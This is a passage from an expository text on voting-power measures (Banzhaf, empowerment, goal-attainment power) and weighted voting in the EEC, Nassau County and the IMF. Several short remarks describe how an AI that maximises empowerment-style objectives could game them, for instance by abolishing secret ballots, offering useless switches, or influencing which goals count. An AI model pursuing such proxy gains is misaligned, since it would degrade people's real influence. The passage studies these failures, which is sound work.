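When s is 1/2, empowerment is 0.322 bits, the same as for the switch with the loose wire. When s is 1/4, it is log₂(1 + 0.25 × 0.75³), or 0.145 bits. The member of the unanimous group is decisive less often than the member of the five-person majority, but she has more empowerment if both see only the outcome.

| Rule and voter | Passes if she votes yes | Passes if she votes no | Bits if she sees the other votes (β) | Bits if she sees only the outcome |
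|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 2, 1, 1], chair | 3/4 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1], A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| Unanimity among three | 1/4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.145 |
| Majority among three | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.189 |
| Majority among five | 11/16 | 5/16 | 0.375 | 0.104 |

Raising the committee's quota from 3 to 4 means that all three members must vote yes for a proposal to pass. A's Banzhaf measure stays at 1/4, but her empowerment over an outcome-only channel nearly triples, from 0.049 to 0.145 bits. The channel's capacity rises because a proposal can now pass only if she votes yes, so whenever one passes, her vote is known.

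It is doubtful that this makes her more influential. When she votes no under unanimity, three times in four the proposal would have failed even with her support. Her probability of getting the outcome she votes for, 1/2 + β/2, is 0.625 under unanimity among three and 0.6875 under majority among five, so the outcome-only figure is higher under the rule that gives her the outcome she votes for less often. Unanimity still gives her 0.138 bits if she votes by coin toss instead of voting yes at the best frequency, about 38%, so the maximisation in the definition of capacity doesn't explain the difference.

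The figures also depend on how the group publishes its votes. Suppose a five-member council that used to announce only its decisions starts to list how each member voted. A member's empowerment, calculated without her own entry in the list, rises from 0.104 to 0.375 bits, even though no member's chance of changing a decision is any different. An AI system that tried to increase the members' empowerment could therefore do so by abolishing the secret ballot.

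### Control and informativeness

Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting power: An information theory approach*, similarly distinguished two notions of a voter's power. They wanted a measure that still worked when voters depend on one another and some coalitions are more likely than others. A voter's "control" is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains after everybody else has voted. Her "informativeness" is the average amount by which her vote alone reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

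If everyone tosses a fair coin, control equals β bits, because once the others have voted, the outcome is still a coin toss if she is decisive and certain if she is not. Informativeness is the mutual information between her vote and the outcome. It equals the capacity of the outcome-only channel under rules that treat yes and no alike, and is somewhat lower under other rules. Unlike capacity, control and informativeness depend on how she votes. A member who always votes yes has neither, because her vote is certain, but she has the same empowerment as anyone else would in her seat. In a later chapter, *The Measurement of Voting Power as a Special Case*, Diskin and Koppel propose a general definition of political power and show that it generalises Banzhaf's when applied to voting.

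The two notions differ completely under an odd voting rule described in *Freedom and Voting Power* (Sher, 2018). Candidate 2 wins if Ann and Bob vote alike, and candidate 1 wins if they vote differently. Ann is always decisive, since changing her vote always changes the winner. But if Bob votes by tossing a coin, each candidate wins half the time however Ann votes. Sher concludes that neither voter has any power, and that decisiveness measures power only under rules where a vote for a candidate can never make that candidate lose.

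Ann's empowerment is 0 bits if she sees only the winner and 1 bit if she also sees Bob's vote. Sher's conclusion is right if Ann votes without knowing Bob's vote, but if she could see it first, she could choose the winner. If she learns it only afterwards, her empowerment is still calculated as 1 bit, although she couldn't have used it to choose the winner. This problem doesn't arise under ordinary yes-or-no rules, because someone who wants a proposal to pass does best to vote yes whatever the others do.

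### Two sets of axioms for freedom

Economists have tried to measure a person's freedom of choice, and their axioms lead to both of these answers. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, imagines a policy maker who compares institutions without knowing anyone's preferences. The policy maker knows each institution's rules and how often people in each role follow each strategy.

The policy maker's ranking must satisfy six axioms. It must be complete and transitive, it must not change abruptly when behaviour changes slightly, and it must treat two institutions as equal if their strategies lead to the same chances of the same outcomes. Where chance alone determines what happens, the policy maker must follow ordinary expected-utility theory. The fifth axiom, Strategy Independence, applies when the policy maker learns that an apparent choice is not one, for example that genes determine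 who dislikes bitter vegetables. The value lost must not depend on what other choices people have. Under the last axiom, Subprocess Monotonicity, improving one part of an interaction improves the whole, as long as the outcomes of that part cannot arise elsewhere. Without this condition, the policy maker would have to regard a choice between standing and standing as equal to a choice between sitting and standing.

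Rommeswinkel proves that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when it is based on the sum of two terms for each person: the expected value the policy maker places on the person's outcomes, and a constant times the mutual information between her strategies and her outcomes. If the policy maker values all outcomes equally, only the mutual information matters. The theorem requires at least four pairs of outcomes that the policy maker regards as different for each person, so the axioms must hold over a wider range of choices than one yes-or-no vote. For a single vote, the measure is the same as informativeness. It therefore ranks unanimity among three above majority among five when everyone votes by coin toss.

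Rommeswinkel uses observed behaviour instead of capacity because capacity counts an option at full value, however terrible its consequences. His main example is Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s, where the law did not oblige any bus passenger to give up a seat to another. Drivers nevertheless made Black passengers stand for white ones, and the police arrested the few who refused. If one passenger in a thousand refuses and each refusal leads to arrest, the mutual information between choice and outcome is only 0.011 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because standing and being arrested are distinguishable outcomes. Mutual information can also understate freedom, since it is close to zero when nearly everyone freely chooses the same thing. Rommeswinkel limits this problem by measuring the freedom of a role, such as passenger, rather than of the individual who occupies it.

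Sher (2020), in *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, instead starts from a judge who values flexibility and does not favour any outcome in advance. In a yes-or-no vote, this judge assumes the voter is equally likely to want the proposal to pass or fail, and values the vote by the voter's average chance of getting the outcome she wants, which is Penrose's 1/2 + β/2. Neutral judges may differ in how much they think is at stake, but Sher shows that with two outcomes they all rank votes by β, so their consensus coincides with Banzhaf power.

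Sher's approach differs from Rommeswinkel's on an axiom called independence. Consider a person who may go to prison abroad and will otherwise become a citizen of either the United States or Canada. Sher argues that if the risk of prison is the same in both cases, only the freedom that each citizenship offers should affect the comparison. Mutual information and capacity both violate this axiom. Suppose that in each group a coin toss determines whether the vote counts and, if it doesn't, a second toss picks the outcome. Adding this same risk to both groups reverses the ranking of their members. The member of the unanimous three falls from 0.145 bits to 0.013, while the member of the five-person majority falls from 0.104 to 0.026.

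Rommeswinkel requires independence only where nobody has any influence, because a policy maker may prefer uncertainty that comes from people's choices to uncertainty that comes from chance. That is a fair reason to value choice over chance, but it doesn't explain why an irrelevant coin toss should change which of two voters has more influence. For a single yes-or-no vote, Sher's axiom seems more plausible, and it supports β.

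### Menus

Another approach leads to β by counting outcomes. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study strategy-proof procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes that she could bring about by changing her report while the others' reports stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter has two outcomes on her menu and any other voter has one, so

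expected menu size = 1 + P(she is decisive).

When a voter can see the other votes, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of her menu's size, which is 1 if she is decisive and 0 if she is not. Her expected menu size is 1 plus the probability that she is decisive, whatever we assume about how the others vote. For the chair, that probability is 3/4 if the others toss coins (the Banzhaf measure) and 2/3 if all voters share an unknown leaning (the Shapley–Shubik index), so the chair's expected menu size is 1 + 3/4 under the first assumption and 1 + 2/3 under the second.

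Basteck and Lojkine also prove that one strategy-proof procedure leaves everyone at least as well off as another, and sometimes leaves someone better off, exactly when each person's menu always contains everything on their menu under the other procedure, and someone's menu sometimes contains more. They assume that any outcome could be a person's favourite. Their result can't be used to tell whether A gains when the committee's quota rises from 3 to 4, because each quota sometimes gives her a choice that the other does not.

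A person's "freedom" is her influence on the outcomes that matter to her, and her "power over others" is her influence on the outcomes that matter to them. When each person receives something of her own, she can gain freedom without gaining power over others. For example, a tenant can get a working light switch without affecting her neighbours. In a vote everyone shares one outcome, so a member who gains freedom gains the same amount of power over the others. If the tenant gets a larger say in the building's budget, she also gains influence over what her neighbours pay.

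### Correlated votes

So far, the voters have been independent, so any association between a person's vote and the outcome has come from her influence. Real votes are often correlated. Sher gives the example of James Comey's announcement a few days before the 2016 US presidential election, which plausibly affected many voters at once. A vote and the outcome may then be associated because of a common cause, and information can measure how well the vote predicts the outcome even when the vote has no effect on it.

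D is an extreme case because she has no vote on the committee but always wants what the chair wants. If she fills in a ballot that nobody counts, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 when she marks yes and never when she marks no. Game theorists call the difference between these two observed probabilities a person's prediction value. D has no chance of being decisive, but her prediction value is 3/4, the same as the chair's, and her ballot provides 0.549 bits of information about the outcome.

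Control can be just as misleading. If A always votes as the chair does, the outcome always matches A's vote, so her informativeness is 1 bit, the maximum. Her control is 0, because the chair's vote already reveals hers. Neither figure reflects her actual influence, since she could still change the outcome a quarter of the time if she stopped following the chair.

A shared leaning has a milder effect of the same kind. If three voters decide by majority and share an unknown leaning, the proposal passes with probability 5/6 when a given member votes yes and 1/6 when she votes no. The difference is 2/3, but she is decisive only 1/3 of the time. The rest of the association arises because her yes vote makes it more likely that the others lean towards yes too. Treating the whole association as influence would put her empowerment at 0.350 bits instead of 0.082.

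Voting records alone cannot always show how much a person's vote influences the outcome, as opposed to predicting it. Suppose A and B always vote alike in the records, and the chair votes by tossing a coin. The proposal passes half the time when A votes yes and never when she votes no. If B copies A, changing A's vote also changes B's, so her influence on the outcome is 1/2, twice her chance of being decisive with B's vote held fixed. If A copies B, changing her vote does not change B's, and her influence is only 1/4. Her empowerment, measured over a channel whose only output is the outcome, is 0.322 bits in the first case and 0.049 bits in the second, although the records are identical.

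Rommeswinkel deals with this by requiring people's strategies to be uncorrelated and any common cause to be modeled explicitly. In one of his examples, the driver discriminates on hot days, when the passenger walks, and obeys the law on cool days, when she takes the bus. Each of them would seem to have complete control over how she travels. Once the model includes the weather as a chance event, both follow a fixed plan, and the apparent control disappears. Empowerment avoids the error in principle, because its definition takes the maximum over actions that the agent sets freely. Estimating empowerment from past votes would still require knowing why the votes were correlated.

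### More than two options

With three or more options, a voter can switch her vote in more than one way. Suppose that three tenants choose between a new roof, a lift and a garden by plurality, with ties broken by lot, and that two of them each pick an option at random. If those two agree, which happens a third of the time, the third tenant cannot change the result. If one picks the roof and the other the lift, she can secure either of those, but a vote for the garden only produces a three-way tie. She can therefore affect the result two-thirds of the time, but she is never able to secure whichever of the three options she wants.

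Capacity needs no new definition here. The option that she votes for wins with probability 17/27 and each of the others with probability 5/27, so if she sees only the result she has

log₂ 3 − H(17/27, 5/27, 5/27) = 0.264 bits,

out of a possible 1.585. This is an advantage over the Banzhaf measure, although the figure does not show whether the options she can secure are ones she would want.

Sher extends decisiveness to several candidates and proves that it gives only an upper limit on a voter's power because, as in Ann and Bob's election, the best vote may depend on how others vote. If the other tenants' votes are split between the roof and the lift, someone who likes the garden best and the lift second may do better by voting for the lift. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, if voters may have any preferences, such situations arise under every non-dictatorial,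 deterministic rule that can select any of three or more options. Basteck and Lojkine avoid the problem by considering only strategy-proof procedures, which excludes most ordinary elections with several candidates.

Neutral judges can also disagree when there are more than two outcomes. In one election, a voter chooses freely between two of three candidates. In another, she chooses among all three, but her choice counts only two times in three, and a fixed candidate wins otherwise. A judge who expects her to want exactly one of the candidates gives her a 2/3 chance of being satisfied in the first election and a 7/9 chance in the second. A judge who expects her to be content with any candidate but one puts the chances at 1 and 8/9, and so ranks the elections the other way. Sher therefore leaves some pairs of elections unranked.

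Another extension comes from machine learning, where several classifiers vote on an item's label. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, give a group of classifiers a score of 1 if the correct label wins outright, 1/k if it is in a k-way tie for first, and 0 if it loses. A classifier's Banzhaf value is the average change in score when it joins a group. If two classifiers are right and one is wrong, each right one has a value of 1/2 and the wrong one has a value of −1/4. Fractions and negative numbers appear because the calculation compares casting a particular vote with not voting. The value measures how much that vote helped, which is useful for deciding which classifiers to remove. A voter's influence, however, depends on what she could have changed by voting differently.

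The yes-or-no indices may be good enough for some purposes. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) find that these indices approximate success well in weighted committees that use other voting procedures. But a member can succeed just by agreeing with the majority, so this finding does not show that the indices also approximate influence when there are several options.

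## Goal-attainment power applied to a single vote

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person could bring about and tell apart, but not whether she could bring about the one she wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that AI systems instead use a measure based on attaining goals. A system that uses this measure works from a list of goals a person might have and a model of how she would act if she had each one, so it doesn't need to know what anyone wants.

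Heitzig and Potham consider the ability to attain goals a key aspect of power, but channel capacity does not refer to goals. They also object that capacity assumes a person never makes mistakes. They intend their measure to reflect what people with limited attention and knowledge would actually achieve.

### From goals to a number

A goal is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. Let C(g) be the probability that she attains goal g if she pursues it, reduced by a constant factor for each step she has to wait. If the goal already holds, C(g) is 1. Her power is

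I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all her possible goals,

where ζ (zeta) is a number that determines how much more a near-certain goal counts than a doubtful one. If she can choose among k goals and is sure to attain whichever she chooses, I is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this from axioms. For a single goal, C must be 0 exactly when she has no chance of attaining the goal, and 1 only when the goal already holds. Otherwise, C may depend only on how its values are distributed one step later. These and some technical conditions allow a family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose a discounted probability for pragmatic reasons.

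The axioms for combining goals are more restrictive. The names of the goals must not matter, a better chance at any goal must increase power, and a goal she cannot attain must add nothing. If two situations give her the same chance at some goal, that chance must not affect which of them gives her more power. These conditions imply that I depends on a sum with one term per goal. Two further axioms lead to the exponent and the logarithm. They require that delaying all goals equally never changes a ranking and that power adds up across unrelated activities.

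Under the remaining axiom, the reliability preference, power increases when some probability moves from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. This requires ζ to be greater than 1. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. When ζ is 1, the sum is 2 for both people. When ζ is 2, it is still 2 for the first person but 1 for the second.

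### Mistakes and long menus

Suppose a person chooses from a menu in which each option leads to a different goal, and she picks the option she wants e^b times as often as each of the others. The larger b is, the fewer mistakes she makes. Heitzig and Potham show that her power is greatest with about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. If b is 3 and ζ is 2, this is 19 options, and she picks the one she wants 53% of the time. Beyond that number, her mistakes reduce her power more than the extra choice increases it. A system that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. So would one that maximised I with ζ set to 1, because the best number of options is then infinite.

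Mistakes also give the system a reason to ask for confirmation. In another example, a person tells a robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.96, but a second lowers it slightly because of the delay and the added risk of a wrong answer.

### From possible goals to fair coins

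Suppose each voter in a yes-or-no vote has two possible goals, that the proposal passes or that it fails. To calculate one voter's chances of attaining a goal, the system has to predict how the others will vote without knowing what they want. Under the first of Heitzig and Potham's axioms for C, it averages other people's behaviour over all their possible goals. Someone who wants the proposal to pass votes yes and someone who wants it to fail votes no, so each of the other voters votes yes with probability one half. The 2025 paper specifies that people's goals are drawn independently and uniformly, so their votes are independent too. The Banzhaf measure also treats votes as independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

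Heitzig and Potham's reasons are also similar to Banzhaf's. He would not guess how people will vote, and they do not want an AI system to rely on guesses about people's goals, which change and are hard to identify from behaviour. But if the system assumed a shared unknown leaning instead of independent goals, the same calculation would give a voter's Shapley–Shubik index.

Whether the others vote like fair coins also depends on how the system lists the goals. Suppose it lists two versions of success, a new roof by spring and a new roof by autumn, and one version of failure. If both versions of success require a yes vote, averaging over the three goals makes each of the others vote yes with probability two-thirds. In a five-person group that decides by majority, a member is then decisive with probability 0.296 instead of 0.375, although neither the rule nor the people have changed. Heitzig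 and Potham recognise that such lists can distort the measure and suggest using every possible state of the world as a goal. The measure then depends on how finely the system divides the world into states.

### The Banzhaf measure recovered

Heitzig and Potham require every state, including the one before the vote, to belong to some goal. The goal containing the state before the vote is already satisfied, so it adds 1 to everyone's sum, which raises all the values without changing their order. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) omits this goal and allows both ζ = 1 and no discounting. The calculations below follow that paper.

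As before, let a be the probability that the proposal passes whichever way she votes. If she wants it to pass, she votes yes and succeeds with probability a + β. If she wants it to fail, she votes no and succeeds with probability 1 − a. When ζ is 1, her power is therefore

I = log₂[(a + β) + (1 − a)] = log₂(1 + β).

This ranks voters in the same order as the Banzhaf measure. A voter who decides alone has 1 bit of power, and one whose vote never matters has 0. The sum, 1 + β, is also the voter's expected menu size, and half of it is her probability of success in Penrose's sense.

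If she casts the wrong vote with probability ε, the sum becomes 1 + (1 − 2ε)β. A 10% error rate reduces the power of a voter in a five-person majority vote from 0.459 bits to 0.379. The other voters' mistakes make no difference, because each of them is still equally likely to vote either way. Neither kind of mistake affects her empowerment.

### The effect of preferring reliability

The agreement with Banzhaf depends on ζ = 1, which the reliability preference rules out. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. If a person can secure any of k outcomes, her power is log₂ k. If one outcome is certain whatever she does, her power is 0. If all k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, a case they interpret as nature having all the power, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2, this is −log₂ k, the negative of her power in the first case.

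| Rule and voter | β | Passes if she wants it to | Fails if she wants it to | I when ζ = 1 | I when ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 2, 1, 1], chair | 0.750 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.644 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1], A | 0.250 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.322 | −0.300 |
| Unanimity among three | 0.250 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.087 |
| Majority among three | 0.500 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.585 | 0.170 |
| Majority among five | 0.375 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 0.459 | −0.081 |
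| No vote, every proposal fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When ζ is 2, a member of the three-person committee that requires unanimity has more power than a member of the five-person committee that decides by majority, although she is decisive less often. Empowerment over the outcome alone produced the same reversal. The reliability preference also directly implies that A gains power when the committee's quota rises from 3 to 4. Her chance of getting a proposal passed falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and her chance of getting one defeated rises from 3/4 to 1. This shifts a probability of 1/4 from the less attainable goal to the more attainable one, which is an increase in power under the axiom.

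A little algebra isolates the cause. Let q be the probability that a proposal passes when everyone, including her, votes by coin toss. When ζ is 2, the sum inside the logarithm is

[(1 + β)² + (1 − 2q)²] / 2.

The first square depends only on how often she is decisive. The second depends on how far the rule favours one outcome, and it is the same for every member of a group. Goal-attainment power therefore still ranks members of the same group by β, but a lopsided rule raises it for all of them.

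In the last row of the table, a landlord abolishes a five-member tenants' council and announces that every proposal will fail. In the model of this one vote, each member's power rises from −0.081 to 0, so a total that increases with each person's power would rise too. The same happens under any rule that treats yes and no alike, for members with a β below 0.414. Lowering ζ makes the problem less common, but it disappears only at ζ = 1. At ζ = 1.1, it still affects members with a β below 0.065.

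The example of the two coin tosses does not justify this result, because the person with certain outcomes there had a real choice between them, while the landlord's tenants have certainty without any choice. In a vote, the other voters are what Heitzig and Potham call nature, and uncertainty about their decisions lowers a voter's measured power in a way that a foregone conclusion does not. For comparing votes under different rules, ζ = 1 is the better choice, but it gives up both the reliability preference and the protection against overlong menus.

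### A chain from goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect goal attainment with empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. It measures how much an observer who doesn't know her goal would learn about it by watching. They prove that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actions ≤ empowerment.

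The floor is calculated from I. An observer who sees a goal come about can guess that she was pursuing it. If she usually attains her goals, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the observer can remain about her goal. The second inequality holds because her goal can affect events only through what she does. The third holds because empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of acting, including the way she actually acts.

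In a yes-or-no vote, the observer guesses correctly with probability (1 + β)/2. When ζ is 1, the floor is

1 − h((1 − β)/2),

which is the capacity formula for rules that treat yes and no alike. For a member of a five-person majority who sees only the outcome, all four quantities are therefore equal, at 0.104 bits. For a member of the unanimous three, the floor is 0.046 bits, the next two quantities are 0.138, and empowerment is 0.145. The floor depends only on β, so it puts the five-person majority ahead. When ζ is 2, the floor for the five-person majority drops to 0 and guarantees nothing.

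The inequalities do not hold in reverse. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. A robot can give her control of either the doors or a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals. With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step, which gives her 3 log₂ 8, or 9 bits, of empowerment. With the doors, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or stay outside, which gives her log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the board and leave her unable to enter any room. Similarly, a voting terminal with many working display settings but dead yes and no buttons could give a voter high empowerment without any influence on the vote.

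### A machine that inverts ballots

Goal revelation has a different weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it stays the same when an interface is rewired so that pursuing each goal produces what pursuing another goal used to produce, because the results are as easy to tell apart as before. If pursuing one goal never brought about another before the rewiring, every goal now fails. In their smallest example, a working interface delivers whichever of two goals the person pursues 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that is the same for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the rewiring, but the person's chance of getting what she wants falls from 0.9 to 0.

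A voting machine that secretly inverts ballots has the same effect. If one tenant decides alone, the outcome still depends entirely on which button she presses, so her empowerment is 1 bit. The outcome also reveals her goal completely to anyone who knows about the inversion. But she always gets the opposite of what she wants, so both values of C are 0 and I falls from 1 bit to minus infinity.

A voter in a group whose ballot is inverted can still get the outcome she wants, because the other voters sometimes produce it. Under majority rule among five voters, her chance of success falls from 11/16 to 5/16, and with ζ = 1 her goal-attainment power falls from 0.459 to log₂(1 − β), or −0.678. Her empowerment does not change, and neither does her Banzhaf measure, since the inversion doesn't affect whether switching her vote would switch the outcome.

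It does so only because the voter doesn't know about the inversion. If she found out, she would press the opposite button, and her power would be 0.459 again. An AI system that wrongly believed she knew would also calculate 0.459, even while the machine inverted her vote. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that the floor applies to the person in the robot's model, and to the actual person only so far as the model is accurate.

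They also propose a way to monitor deployed systems without modelling hypothetical goals. It uses records of interactions and the goals people pursued to compare how often people attained their goals with how often the results would have satisfied a randomly chosen goal. The difference between the two rates gives a lower bound on goal revelation. The direction of the difference matters because an inverted machine also produces one, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in that case people succeed less often than chance.

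Luck is harder to exclude. D, who has no vote but always wants what the chair wants, gets her way in seven of eight cases, compared with half by chance. The formula gives her 0.456 bits of goal revelation, although she has no influence. The bound is correct, since the outcome does reveal what she wanted, but her goal is linked to the outcome through the chair's vote. This breaks the assumption that a goal affects events only through the person's own actions. In a group whose members often agree, a monitor based on this formula could show them as still having power after they had lost their votes.

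### Simulations and untested claims

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 situations. In every situation, a simulated person had eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. The outcomes were also her possible goals, and she always took the action most likely to achieve her current goal. The simulations used ζ = 1 and no discounting.

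The inequalities are theorems, so the finding that they held in all 50,000 situations only checks the calculations. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation, out of 50, in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor were in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. The situation with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

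Agreement was lower with more actions and outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the design also favoured agreement, because it included no useless switches or rewired interfaces. Each situation had one simulated person, and none involved a vote.

There is even less evidence on how an AI system would behave if it pursued goal-attainment power. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot and one simulated human shared a small grid, and a locked door kept the human out of part of it. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. No other person's choices affected what the human could reach. The 2026 paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments, and leaves large-scale calculation and tests to a companion paper.

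Heitzig and Potham also leave open how one person's choices affect other people's power to attain their goals, which is central to any vote. They ask independent researchers to look for failures, including convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself, and warn that a robot could raise its score by influencing which goals count.

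## Weighted voting: votes held and influence held

The Treaty of Rome gave the six founding members of the European Economic Community different numbers of votes in its Council of Ministers. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, a rule written as [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

### Luxembourg's vote

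Under this rule, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. It would have mattered only if the other members' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls this the most famous case in which voting weight and voting power differ. But many of the Council's decisions required unanimity, and Luxembourg could veto those.

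To find the other members' Banzhaf measures, we go through the 32 ways in which a member's five colleagues could vote. France was decisive when its colleagues cast between 8 and 11 yes votes. This happened if West Germany and Italy both voted yes and at most one of Belgium and the Netherlands did (three patterns), or if only one of West Germany and Italy voted yes and both Belgium and the Netherlands did (two patterns). Luxembourg could vote either way in each of these five patterns, so France was decisive in ten of the 32 cases. Belgium was decisive in six, when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large members voted yes, whichever way Luxembourg voted.

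| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive patterns | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 10/32 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 6/32 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

France had twice as many votes as Belgium but was decisive only five-thirds as often.

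Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973. The four largest members then had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5 each, Denmark and Ireland 3 each, and Luxembourg 2, and a proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its vote could now be decisive. This happened when the other members cast exactly 40 votes in favour, either from the four largest alone or from three of them together with Belgium and the Netherlands. These cases make up five of the 256 ways the other eight members could vote, so Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure rose from 0 to about 0.02, while France's fell from 0.313 to 0.207.

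Political scientists call this the paradox of new members. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, trace it to 1970s work by Steven Brams and Paul Affuso, and report that Felsenthal and Machover do not consider it paradoxical. It is surprising only to someone who expects influence to follow the share of votes. Luxembourg's single vote had been useless because of how the other weights added up, and enlargement changed those weights. If all members vote by coin toss, Luxembourg's chance of getting the outcome it voted for rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

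### Nassau County and the courts

In 1964, half the members of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York, were in the same position as Luxembourg. The six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes had at least 59 between them, enough to pass a proposal. If only one of those three voted yes, the proposal could get at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes, so it failed. The three therefore decided every proposal by simple majority among themselves, and each had a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. The other three members, who represented North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove, held almost 22% of the votes between them but were never decisive.

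According to *Calculating Corruption*, a textbook chapter on voting power, this board prompted Banzhaf to develop his index. His 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, argued that giving legislators votes in proportion to population does not give them proportional power. New York's highest court accepted the argument two years later in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, a case about the boards of Washington and Saratoga Counties. The court held that a member's ability to cast the decisive vote should be proportional to the population she represents, so a member representing 5% of the county would have 5% of the voting power. Counties would need a computer analysis to show that their weights met this standard.

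The court's standard concerns each member's share of power, which the Banzhaf index measures, not how often each member is decisive. In principle, a county could meet the standard with a quota so high that proposals rarely passed and members were rarely decisive.

The US Supreme Court rejected the Banzhaf index in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). On New York City's Board of Estimate, the mayor and two other citywide officials had 2 votes each, and the five borough presidents had 1 vote each. Staten Island therefore had the same vote as Brooklyn, which had more than six times as many people. The city defended the arrangement with a calculation based on the index. The Court answered that the method was theoretical and did not reflect how the board worked in practice, where members' real power was difficult to determine and kept changing. It preferred to compare district populations, although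 it acknowledged that this approach might also be imperfect.

The Court was right that the index measures a priori power, which can differ greatly from actual power. But comparing populations does not show how a board works in practice either. The advantage of comparing populations is that judges can do it without choosing a model of how members vote.

Weighted voting continued in New York after the ruling. Nassau County gave it up in the 1990s, after a federal court ruled against its board, but other counties, including Columbia and Washington, kept weighted boards into the 2020s.

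### Changing the quota

The quota can matter as much as the weights. If the 1958 Council had required 11 votes instead of 12, Luxembourg would have been decisive whenever the other members cast exactly 10 votes in favour. Six of the 32 ways they could vote give that total, so Luxembourg would have had the same Banzhaf measure as Belgium and the Netherlands, even though each of them had twice as many votes.

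This can happen even if the members' weights are almost equal, as *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) concludes from a study of randomly drawn weights. Suppose that four members have 10 votes each and a fifth has 9. With a quota of 40, a proposal passes only if all four members with 10 votes support it, and their votes are enough, so the fifth member is powerless. With a quota of 39, any four of the five can pass a proposal, so all five have equal power.

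Whoever sets the quota can therefore strengthen or weaken a member without changing anybody's votes. Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues (2012), in *Manipulating the quota in weighted voting games*, studied how far a central authority could change members' power in this way. Zick, Skopalik and Elkind showed in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* that it is easy to find a quota that gives a chosen member the highest possible Shapley–Shubik index. But checking whether a particular quota does so is coNP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a manageable time.

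The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a large modern example. Each of its 191 member countries has a governor on its Board of Governors. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial contribution. The Board usually needs 50% of the votes to pass a proposal, but some important decisions need 85%. Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf index for quotas from 50% to 87%.

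| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index at a 50% quota | Banzhaf index at an 85% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.58% |
| Luxembourg | 0.29% | 0.27% | 0.48% |

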